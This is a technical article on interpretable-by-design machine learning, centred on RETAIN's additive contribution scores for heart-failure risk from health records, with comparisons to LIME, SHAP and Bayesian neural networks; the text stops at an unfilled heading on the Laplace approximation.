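# Ante-hoc explainability: RETAIN, Bayesian deep learning and other models built to be interpretable

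## What it means to build an explanation into a model

Ante-hoc explainability means designing a machine learning model's structure or training so that its own computation provides the explanation for its predictions. The usual alternative, post-hoc explanation, applies a separate method to a model that has already been trained to find out what drove its predictions. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that draws many of its examples from medicine and that developed around black boxes, which are models whose route from input to output people cannot follow.

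*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that predicts heart-failure risk by adding up one term for each diagnosis, drug or procedure in a patient's record. A doctor can therefore see what produced a score from the model's own arithmetic. For one real patient, the paper reports a risk of 0.2474, or about one in four. The terms for a recent heart-rhythm disorder, valve disease and coronary atherosclerosis were large, while those for skin complaints from earlier visits were very small. To explain a black box's score, a second program could delete diagnoses, record how the score changed, and list the deletions that mattered. That list might look like RETAIN's explanation, but it would only be an estimate of the model's calculation, which RETAIN's terms show directly.

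A doctor has good reason to ask how a model reached its prediction. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This pattern was correct in the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently would have taken that treatment away.

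### From a medical record to a risk score

An electronic health record (EHR) stores a patient as a series of dated visits, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The coding systems are very detailed, and ICD-9, the system for diagnoses, has about 14,000 codes. Choi and colleagues merged these into 283 groups. Drugs and procedures brought the total to 615 groups, so each visit became a row of 615 zeros and ones. An average visit had about three codes, so nearly all of the row was zeros.

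A neural network turns such a row into a prediction through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction for a patient whose outcome is known, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and every weight shifts slightly to reduce that error. Each step is easy to understand, but the number of steps makes a prediction hard to follow. Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, that one prediction can take millions of multiplications.

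Networks for medical records usually start by replacing each code with an embedding, a list of numbers (128 in RETAIN) learned along with the rest of the network. A recurrent neural network (RNN) then processes the visits in order, updating a running summary at each one. This lets the network take account of order but also makes it hard to interpret, because by the last visit the summary blends the first diagnosis with everything that came after it.

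Attention came into use in machine translation, where compressing a whole sentence into one list of numbers works badly. For each word it produces, the model computes a weight αᵢ for every word i of the original sentence and forms the weighted sum c = Σ αᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the list of numbers representing word i. In a medical model, visits can take the place of words. Anyone can inspect the attention weights, but researchers have disputed since 2019 whether a large weight shows the reason for the model's output.

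The AUC (area under the curve) is a measure of accuracy used throughout this literature. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops a disease above a random patient who does not. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. In the heart-failure study by Choi and colleagues, 3,884 patients developed the disease and 28,903 did not, so a program that called everybody healthy would have been right 88 percent of the time, but its AUC would have been only 0.5.

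### The Latin names and what they cover

In *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) distinguished post-hoc from ante-hoc explainability, using Latin terms taken from legal usage. Post-hoc ("after this") methods explain the predictions of an existing model, while ante-hoc ("before this") explainability is designed into the model's structure. Their post-hoc examples included LIME and BETA, which approximate a black box with a simpler model. They listed no neural networks among their ante-hoc examples, which included linear regression, decision trees, fuzzy inference systems (rules whose conditions can be partly true) and the additive models that Caruana's group had applied to medical data.

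Lipton contrasted post-hoc explanation with transparency, which he divided into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if a person can say what each part means, and algorithmically transparent if a person can at least prove things about how its training behaves. Lipton also argued that no type of model is inherently transparent, since a deep decision tree or a linear model with a great many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

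Ante-hoc explainability has several names, which some researchers treat as synonyms and others distinguish. The chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* in an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook sorted methods into "intrinsic" and "post hoc"; the current edition uses "interpretable by design" and lists "intrinsically" and "inherently interpretable" as synonyms. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from thirteen publications, one of which treats ante-hoc explainability, intrinsic interpretability and transparent model design as the same thing. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) instead reserves "inherently interpretable" for models that need no special intervention in their design, which excludes many ante-hoc neural networks. Sokol and Vogt (2023) found in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability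 for High-stakes Domains* that researchers use "post-hoc" fairly consistently but use "ante-hoc" for several incompatible things.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful criterion. An interpretable component is intrinsic if it lies on the computation path, so that changing it changes the output. For example, removing the valve-disease term from RETAIN's sum lowers the risk score, whereas removing a line from a post-hoc method's list leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

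Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025) use a looser definition in *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*. They call any method ante-hoc if it generates an explanation automatically during training or use. They describe interpretability as "strong" if the interpretable component helps to produce the output and "weak" if it only influences training. A weakly interpretable model fails the test that Gao and colleagues propose, because changing its explanation can't change its predictions.

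Passing this test shows that a component matters to the output, but not whether anyone can tell what the component means. Every weight in an ordinary black-box network also passes, because it lies on the computation path.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a finished model

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a black box's prediction using only the model's outputs. It describes the case as a list of parts that are present or absent, such as the words of a text or the symptoms of a patient. It makes many altered copies by switching off parts at random, gets the black box's prediction for each copy, and gives more weight to copies close to the original. It then fits a linear model g, with a capped number of terms, to those predictions by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f is the black box, z runs over the copies and π(z) is the closeness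 weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For a diagnosis of flu, for example, sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against.

Such a list can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used one to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was 94 percent accurate on held-out data, but they found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. However, g is a linear approximation, and no short linear model will match the black box where it curves sharply even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and aimed for faithfulness near the prediction being explained.

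Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took SHAP from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players. Suppose that the average predicted risk is 10 percent. For patients known to have valve disease it is 20 percent, for those known to have an arrhythmia 14, and for those with both 30. If valve disease comes first, it adds 10 points and the arrhythmia adds another 10. If the arrhythmia comes first, it adds 4 and valve disease adds 16. SHAP averages over the two orders and credits valve disease with 13 points and the arrhythmia with 7, which together make up the 20 points between the average and this patient's score. For M features the general formula is

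φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive split has three properties at once: the parts add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger.

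The number of possible sets of features doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty, so in practice programs estimate the values from samples. They also often treat features as independent, though diagnoses in a medical record seldom are. The values can therefore add up exactly even when the division among features rests on a false assumption.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which anyone could read directly from the model. Molnar takes this as one sign that the border between the two approaches is blurred. Sokol and Vogt conclude, it seems rightly, that where an explanation's information comes from matters more than when the explanation is computed. An explanation extracted from the model's own structure is true to the model even if a separate algorithm extracts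 it afterwards.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it is true to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the system reached its answers. So neither users' approval of an explanation nor their improved performance is evidence that it is faithful.

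Faithfulness is the main argument for building explanations into a model, and it is central to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should not be assumed. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be tested by the same methods and to the same standard as a post-hoc explanation, and they cite attention as a case where the claim is in doubt. *T-MoXAI* (2026) still presents attention as a form of intrinsic interpretability, with RETAIN as the medical example, but also notes that its faithfulness is in question. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, because a single counterexample can nearly always refute it. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

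Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead. In an experiment cited by Sokol and Vogt, people asked to name the most important feature in a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the one at the top, which is not necessarily correct.

### The families of ante-hoc design

| Family | How the model reaches its output | What a person can read off |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and additive models | It adds one term, or the height of one curve, per input | How far each input raised or lowered the score |
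| Decision trees | It follows a chain of yes-or-no questions | The questions and answers behind this prediction |
| Prototype networks | It compares the case with stored typical examples | The examples that the case resembles |
| Concept bottlenecks | It predicts human-named concepts, then uses them to predict the outcome | The concepts that it found present |
| Structured attention (RETAIN) | It weights the inputs so that the score splits into separate contributions | The share of each visit and each code |
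| Bayesian neural networks | It combines predictions over many plausible settings of the weights | How far those predictions disagree |

Some concept bottlenecks have a side channel that lets other information reach the output, because a fixed list of concepts may omit something the task needs. Gao and colleagues still count these models as intrinsic, although the explanation covers only part of the computation.

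Bayesian neural networks differ from the other families because they show how uncertain a prediction is, not the reasons for it. An ordinary network ends training with one value for each weight, whereas a Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The uncertainty of each prediction follows from the posterior, as *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) explains. A doctor would learn whether a predicted risk of 25 percent might easily have been 5 or 60 percent. This is useful to know before acting on the score, but it does not explain why this patient's score is high.

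*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) says that the prior gives these networks limited transparency, but that they lack explanations of individual predictions. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues therefore produced heatmaps of the important parts of the input, as researchers do for black boxes. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) attributes more transparency to the networks, because choosing a prior helps designers analyse which tasks resemble the present one and how to model its noise. This helps the people who build the model, but it doesn't show the doctor what the valve disease contributed to the prediction.

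## How RETAIN splits a prediction into contributions

RETAIN can show how much valve disease added to a patient's predicted risk because part of the network is deliberately simple. Two recurrent networks use the record to compute how much each part of it should count. A simple layer represents the visits, and the rest of the model only multiplies and adds until a final function turns the score into a probability. Choi and colleagues describe this as an inversion of the standard attention model used in translation, where a recurrent network represents the words and a small ordinary network computes the weights.

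### From codes to a risk in five steps

Let xⱼ stand for visit j, a row of 615 zeros and ones. Step 1 multiplies it by a matrix W_emb that has one column for each code:

vⱼ = W_emb xⱼ

Because the row holds only zeros and ones, this is the same as adding together the embeddings of the codes the doctor recorded. For a visit with valve disease and an arrhythmia, the result is the sum of those two codes' embeddings, each a list of 128 numbers, and no other visit affects it.

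In step 2, a recurrent network reads the embeddings and produces a summary gⱼ at each visit. A linear layer reduces the summary to one number, eⱼ = w_α·gⱼ + b_α, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into visit weights:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₗ exp(eₗ)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so one visit can gain weight only if others lose it.

Step 3 uses a second recurrent network, with summaries hⱼ, to compute another set of weights:

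βⱼ = tanh(W_β hⱼ + b_β)

Each βⱼ is a list of 128 numbers, one for each position in the embedding, and the function tanh keeps them between −1 and 1. A reviewer of the paper for the machine learning conference NIPS (2016) asked why the two networks end in different functions. One reason is that tanh allows negative weights, so the same position in an embedding can raise the score at one visit and lower it at another. This explanation comes from *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi, 2020), which adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose in people with diabetes.

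Step 4 weights the visits and adds them up, with ⊙ meaning that two lists are multiplied position by position:

c = Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

Step 5 turns the result into a score s and, for a single disease, into a risk:

s = W·c + b

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here W is a list of 128 output weights and b is a constant called the bias. The second formula is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all these parts together. The only label is whether each patient developed heart failure, so the model has to learn how much weight to give each visit and code.

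### Why the embeddings are so simple

RETAIN lets the patient's history influence the weights but not the visit embeddings they are applied to. If a recurrent network produced the embeddings, as in a standard attention model, a large weight on the fifth visit would apply to a blend of the first five. De Bois and colleagues point out that no one could separate the contributions of the codes within the visit either, because a recurrent network is not linear.

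For the same reason, step 1 can't include even one nonlinear function. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If one code has a 2 in some position of the embedding and another has a −3, their sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The 2 and −3 then no longer add up to the value the model uses. Choi and colleagues suggest that a multilayer network could replace the linear embedding, but the exact split would be lost.

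*PredictPTB* (AlSaad, Malluhi and Boughorbel, 2022) simplifies RETAIN to predict preterm birth. Its embedding includes an activation function such as ReLU or the sigmoid, but its formula for contributions omits it. Unless the function happens to leave its inputs unchanged, the resulting contributions do not add up to the model's score.

The software library PyHealth makes a smaller change, averaging the embeddings of a visit's codes instead of adding them. The split remains exact as long as each term is divided by the number of codes in the visit. But a code's contribution then shrinks whenever the doctor records another code for the same visit, even if the attention weights stay the same.

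### Why the networks read backwards

Both recurrent networks read the visits from latest to first, hence the name REverse Time AttentIoN. Choi and colleagues say that this imitates a doctor, who looks at the recent record first, and they also give two technical reasons for it.

A network that reads forwards computes e₁ and β₁ from the first visit alone, so they would be the same for every later prediction, whatever happened to the patient afterwards. A network that reads backwards reaches the first visit last, so its weights for an old visit can change as the record grows. Recent visits also often deserve more weight than old ones. In a forward reading, eⱼ would then have to keep increasing from one visit to the next, which makes the computation unstable over a long record.

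When the network reads backwards, however, it computes β for the latest visit from that visit alone. Earlier visits can affect it only through the softmax, which scales all of that visit's terms by the same factor. An arrhythmia diagnosed last year can therefore make a newly prescribed drug count for more or less, but it cannot change whether the drug counts for or against heart failure. AlSaad and colleagues avoid this limitation by using a network that reads in both directions.

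The backward order also probably doesn't matter much in general. De Bois and colleagues found no benefit from it in forecasting glucose and concluded that it is not essential to the design. Another NIPS reviewer questioned the assumption that recent events matter most. The complications of diabetes often depend on how long a patient has had the disease, so its first mention in the record may matter more than the latest.

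### The contribution score

The split follows from the five steps by substitution. Putting the formula for c into the formula for the score gives

s = b + Σⱼ αⱼ W·(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

Each visit embedding is itself a sum over codes. If Eₖ is the embedding of code k, then vⱼ = Σₖ xⱼₖ Eₖ, where xⱼₖ is 1 if visit j contains code k and 0 otherwise. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the sum over codes can move to the front:

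s = b + Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ W·(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) xⱼₖ

Each term in this double sum belongs to one code at one visit. Choi and colleagues define it as that code's contribution:

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ W·(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) × xⱼₖ

The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the score, because the derivation only rearranges the model's arithmetic. Uncertainty-aware versions of the model can also keep the formula, as *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018) does.

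The contributions add up on the log-odds scale of the score, so the same contribution changes a risk of 50 percent by many more percentage points than a risk of 2 percent. The last factor, xⱼₖ, is the reading itself for a measurement such as glucose and zero for an absent code, so an absent code always contributes zero. RETAIN therefore cannot show a symptom's absence as a contribution, whereas LIME can list the absence of fatigue as evidence against flu.

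### A worked example

In a small example, a patient has two visits and the model's embeddings have two dimensions. The embedding of code A is (2, 0) and that of code B is (0, 1). Visit 1 contains B, and visit 2 contains both A and B. The output weights are W = (1, 0.5) and the bias is −1. The recurrent networks produce visit weights α = (0.2, 0.8) and the vectors β₁ = (0.5, 0.5) and β₂ = (0.9, 0.2).

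| Code and visit | α | β ⊙ embedding | After multiplying by W and adding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, visit 1 | 0.2 | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A, visit 2 | 0.8 | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| B, visit 2 | 0.8 | (0, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The contributions sum to 1.57. Adding the bias of −1 gives a score of 0.57, which the sigmoid turns into a risk of 64 percent. Going through the five steps in order gives the same score, since c is (1.44, 0.26) and 1 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.26 − 1 = 0.57. Code A contributes 1.44, nearly all of the 1.57, and this multiplies the odds of disease by about 4.2. Code B has two different contributions because its weights differ between the visits.

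Choi and colleagues also say that the largest α shows which visit contributed most, but the example gives a reason to doubt this. If the output weights are changed to W = (2, 1), the visit weights to α = (0.5, 0.5), and the other weights to β₁ = (0.1, 0.1) and β₂ = (0.72, 0.16), the three contributions are still 0.05, 1.44 and 0.08, and the risk is still 64 percent. Yet by their reading of α, the two visits now mattered equally. A NIPS reviewer of the paper raised this problem, noting that multiplying α and dividing β by the same constant leaves the result unchanged. Softmax and tanh limit this rescaling but do not prevent it. The contributions are unaffected because they depend on the product of the weights, so a doctor who wants to compare visits should add up the contributions within each one.

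In *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) call RETAIN the best-known attention model of its kind for health records. They warn that its attention weights measure the importance of intermediate representations, not of the inputs. This warning applies to α and β read on their own, but less to the contributions, which trace the prediction back to the codes.

AlSaad and colleagues went further and removed the visit weights altogether, arguing that β can serve the same purpose. For one woman, their model highlighted visits from the month before the prediction, with codes for anxiety and a throat infection, while RETAIN highlighted visits from several years before the birth, with codes for a positive pregnancy test, contraception and vaginitis. AlSaad and colleagues preferred their model's list because the medical literature links its codes to preterm birth.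 That makes the list more plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it isn't evidence that RETAIN's explanation misrepresents its calculation, since two models can reach a prediction in different ways.

### What happens when a code is deleted

A contribution of 1.44 is the amount by which the score would fall if the patient did not have code A and α and β stayed the same. Choi and colleagues state this condition, holding both fixed when they ask how the prediction changes with the input. But the recurrent networks compute α and β from the record, so deleting A can change them too, and the score may not fall by 1.44.

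Suppose that, without A, the networks produce α = (0.6, 0.4), β₁ = (0.5, 0.9) and β₂ = (0.9, 0.6).

| | Full record | Without A, old attention | Without A, new attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, visit 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| A, visit 2 | 1.44 | – | – |
| B, visit 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Bias | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score | 0.57 | −0.87 | −0.61 |
| Risk | 64% | 30% | 35% |

Deleting code A lowers the score by 1.18, which is 0.26 less than A's contribution of 1.44. The difference arises because code B's two contributions grow by 0.22 and 0.04. A's presence had reduced the attention on B, and the split has no term for that effect. In general, the score falls by the deleted code's contribution minus the total gain in the other contributions.

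The gap was modest here, but nothing in the formula keeps it small. Suppose a patient has a single visit, so that α is 1, and the model has W = (1, 0) and a bias of 0. A blood-pressure check embeds as (1, 0) and valve disease as (0, 2). Since W ignores the second position, valve disease always contributes exactly zero. But the network that computes β receives the second position too, and training could lead it to put 0.9 in the first position of β when valve disease is present and −0.9 when it is absent. Among patients who had the blood-pressure check, the risk is then 71 percent with valve disease and 29 percent without it. Valve disease accounts for the whole difference in risk, yet the split attributes both predictions entirely to the blood-pressure check.

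Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, describe the same weakness in a model for tabular data. Their model multiplies each input xⱼ by a coefficient βⱼ(x) that a network computes from all the inputs. If the network learns the coefficient x₂/x₁ for the first input, that input's term becomes (x₂/x₁) × x₁ = x₂, so the contribution credited to x₁ depends only on x₂.

They report that their tests showed no such problem. In one test, they generated 100,000 cases from a known formula with eight variables, two of which had no effect, and the model gave those two coefficients close to zero. This is encouraging but does not settle the matter for medical records. The formula also contained the product ½x₄x₅, and a model of this form can credit that product to x₄, to x₅ or to both in any proportion without changing any prediction. Diagnoses and drugs interact in the same way, and a NIPS reviewer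 asked how RETAIN could identify such interactions when it reports only one number per code.

De Bois and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the contributions in their glucose model, so that positive and negative values would not cancel out. They concluded that RETAIN does not use readings more than an hour old when forecasting glucose 30 minutes ahead. But they showed only that the old readings have small terms of their own. Those readings also pass through the recurrent networks, where they can alter the weights on recent readings. Testing whether the model ignores the old readings would require changing them, rerunning the whole model and checking whether the forecast changes.

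In an appendix, Choi and colleagues give RETAIN's recurrent networks the date of each visit but leave the dates out of the weighted sum. A two-year gap between visits, for example, can then change the predicted risk without having a contribution of its own.

### Ways to tighten the split

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) consider the general class of models f(x) = θ(x)·x, in which the coefficients θ depend on the input. RETAIN's score has this form, plus a bias, when attention is included in the coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, because θ can contain all the complexity.

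The product rule of calculus shows where it hides. If input k changes slightly, the output changes at the rate

∂f/∂xₖ = θₖ(x) + Σₗ xₗ ∂θₗ/∂xₖ

The first part is the coefficient that a reader sees. The sum, which the reader does not see, is the effect that input k has by changing the coefficients of all the inputs. In RETAIN, it corresponds to the shift in attention. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a training penalty that grows with the difference between the true rate of change and θ. This pushes the sum towards zero, so that near any given case the model behaves like a linear model with coefficients θ.

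Tests of the method used data on criminal reoffending, among other datasets. One test compared the explanations for two people whose records differed only in whether they were African American. The explanations agreed much more with the penalty than without it. A stronger penalty tended to reduce accuracy somewhat, although a mild one often improved it.

The penalty would suit RETAIN less well, since it controls small changes and a diagnosis is either in the record or not. For testing, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recommend removing a feature from their model by setting its coefficient to zero, which leaves the other coefficients unchanged. In the worked example, that test would show a fall of 1.44 but miss the 0.26.

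A stricter solution is to compute each contribution from only one feature's value, as neural additive models do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) warns that a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee that they are meaningful, since they may depend on other features. In a neural additive model, two patients with the same value for a feature always get the same contribution from it, and deleting a code changes the score by exactly the amount shown. This is not true of code B in the worked example, whose contribution at visit 2 is 0.08 with A in the record and 0.12 without it.

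A purely additive model cannot represent a drug that helps patients with one disease and harms patients with another. Designers can add a term for each pair of features, but 615 codes make 188,805 pairs, even ignoring the order of visits. That is too many for a person to read, so in practice a designer has to choose which pairs to keep.

*LiD-GLM* (2026) keeps an ordinary linear model with fixed coefficients and adds a neural term that can correct it. A mathematical limit on how quickly the correction can change guarantees how far the linear part dominates the prediction. The reader therefore knows how much the neural term can matter, even without a full account of it.

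### The one patient in the paper

Choi and colleagues checked RETAIN's explanations on a single patient from the test set, the one with recent heart conditions and earlier skin complaints. In one test, they reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart conditions came first. The predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.090. The heart codes still raised the score, but by less than before. A logistic regression that only counts codes would have given both versions of the record the same risk, so the test shows that RETAIN uses the order of the visits.

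It also shows how much attention can affect a prediction. Converted back to scores, the two risks are about −1.11 and −2.31. The reversed record contained the same codes, with the same embeddings, output weights and bias, so the whole difference of 1.2 came from changes in α and β. The contribution formula holds α and β fixed, which is a major simplification for this patient, at least.

In the other test, Choi and colleagues put the visits back in order and added two kinds of drug used to treat arrhythmia, antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, to the record from day 219. The predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. The drugs had negative contributions, especially towards the end of the record. The contributions of valve disease and arrhythmia at the last visit also became smaller, although the patient's diagnoses had not changed. The drugs therefore lowered the score partly by reducing the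 contributions of these diagnoses, an effect that is not included in the drugs' own contributions.

These tests are weak evidence that the explanations are good. One NIPS reviewer called the evaluation of interpretability anecdotal and asked whether anyone had tested if people found the predictions easier to interpret. Another objected that it involved only one person and no comparison with a simple model such as logistic regression. A third asked why two of the skin codes counted more strongly against heart failure at recent visits, which has no obvious medical explanation. The contributions looked sensible to the researchers who chose the example, but that tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. One way to test faithfulness would be to delete each code in many records, recompute the attention and compare the change in the score with the code's contribution.

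### Why a negative contribution is not a benefit

RETAIN learned which records tend to come before a diagnosis of heart failure. If a drug has a negative contribution, its code lowers the prediction when the attention weights are held fixed, but taking the drug would not necessarily make the patient safer. The model therefore cannot show that proper medication can help the patient reduce the risk of heart failure. Choi and colleagues commented that the lower risk with the two drugs suggests this, and it may well be true.

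A drug can look protective even if it does nothing. Suppose that 100 patients have a mild arrhythmia and 100 have a severe one, and that their records do not distinguish the two. Heart failure develops in 10 percent of the mild cases and 40 percent of the severe ones, with or without the drug. Doctors prescribe the drug in 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones. Among the 100 patients who take it, 16 develop heart failure, compared with 34 of the 100 who do not. A model trained on these records would correctly predict a lower risk for patients with the drug code, but prescribing the drug because of that prediction would not lower a patient's risk.

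Conversely, if doctors reserve a useful drug for their sickest patients, the drug's code will tend to raise the predicted risk, which will seem like a reason not to prescribe it. Treatment decisions also explain why asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data.

Drug codes are especially prone to this because they record a decision as well as a fact about the patient. AlSaad and colleagues found that diagnoses and laboratory orders mostly predicted preterm birth better than drugs and procedures did. They suggest this may be because treatments depend on a doctor's opinion and understanding of the case. In the heart-failure data, a drug code often came from a medication order, which does not prove that the patient took the drug.

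Choi and colleagues added two drugs to the record and changed nothing else, but a real patient who started those drugs might also have had extra appointments, blood tests and other prescriptions, each with its own codes. The fall from 0.2474 to 0.2165 is the model's response to two added codes, and splitting it exactly into contributions does not make it an estimate of what treatment would achieve. To learn what the drugs do, researchers would need a randomised trial, or at least a comparison of patients who were equally ill when some of them began treatment.

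## What Bayesian deep learning reveals about a prediction

RETAIN's contributions describe one trained network. If Choi and colleagues had trained it again from a different random start, the weights would have been different, and the patient with valve disease might have had a different predicted risk and different contributions. Bayesian deep learning shows this variation by keeping many settings of the weights.

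### From one set of weights to a distribution

For any setting w of its weights, a network assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to each outcome y for a patient with record x. Ordinary training looks for the single setting that best fits the outcomes in the training data D. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) work with a distribution over settings instead. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a setting gives to the outcomes in the data, and Bayes' rule uses it to turn the prior p(w) into the posterior:

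p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The prediction for a new patient is an average over all settings, each counted by its posterior probability:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

A simple example is a model with one weight, the amount that valve disease adds to the score. The weight can only be 0 or 2, and the prior makes these equally likely. A patient with valve disease has a risk of 50 percent if the weight is 0 and 88 percent if it is 2. The training data contain three such patients, all of whom developed heart failure. The likelihoods are 0.5³ = 0.125 and 0.88³ = 0.68, so the posterior probabilities are 15 and 85 percent. The average prediction, weighted by these probabilities, is 82 percent, whereas ordinary training would pick the weight that fits better and predict 88 percent. If the data had contained 20 such patients, 18 of whom developed heart failure, the weight of 2 would have had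 more than 99.9 percent of the posterior probability, and the two methods would have given almost the same prediction.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes ordinary training as a crude version of this average, in which one setting gets all the posterior probability. That does little harm when the data leave only one plausible setting, but large networks usually have many settings that fit the training data about equally well and give different predictions for new cases.

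### Why nobody can compute the exact posterior

The obstacle is p(D), the average likelihood over every possible setting. The tiny model had two settings, so p(D) had two terms. RETAIN's embedding matrix alone has 615 × 128 = 78,720 weights, and even if each could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power 78,720 settings. Real weights vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral over 78,720 dimensions, which has no closed-form solution for a neural network. All practical methods therefore replace the posterior with something easier to sample from.

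### Variational inference

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member q closest to the posterior. Blundell and colleagues use a separate bell curve for each weight, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the posterior contains the unknown p(D), but only as a constant, so minimising it is the same as maximising

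E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term measures how well the model fits the data, averaged over settings drawn from q. The second penalizes q for moving away from the prior. With few patients, the penalty dominates and q stays close to the prior. Each extra patient adds to the first term, so the fit matters more and q generally narrows.

Each training step draws a random number ε for each weight from a standard bell curve, sets w = μ + σε, computes the objective with those weights and uses backpropagation to adjust μ and σ. A weight that can vary without making the fit much worse keeps a large σ. Because each weight has both a μ and a σ, the network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one.

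A separate bell curve for each weight cannot represent two weights that compensate for each other, or a posterior with several distant peaks. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, think such simple families are unlikely to contain a good approximation to the posterior, so it is doubtful that even the best member of the family is meaningful.

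### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off random units at each training step, originally to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) instead leaves dropout running and passes the same input through the network many times. Each run switches off different units and gives a somewhat different output. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty.

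Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is a form of variational inference. The distribution q, over weight matrices with randomly zeroed columns, approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Anyone with a network trained with dropout can therefore get uncertainty estimates without retraining it.

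One demonstration used networks trained on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii to make a prediction far outside the period of the data. The ordinary network gave a senseless value with no warning. Monte Carlo dropout also gave a senseless value, but with a wide spread around it, which showed that the prediction was unreliable.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) object that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas designers often fix the dropout rate in advance. The trained weights do depend on the data, but with a fixed rate of one half, each run switches off about half the units whether the hospital has 100 patients or 100,000. A true posterior would usually be much narrower with 100,000 patients. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it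 more plausible to interpret dropout as averaging over many networks that share weights.

### The Laplace approximation

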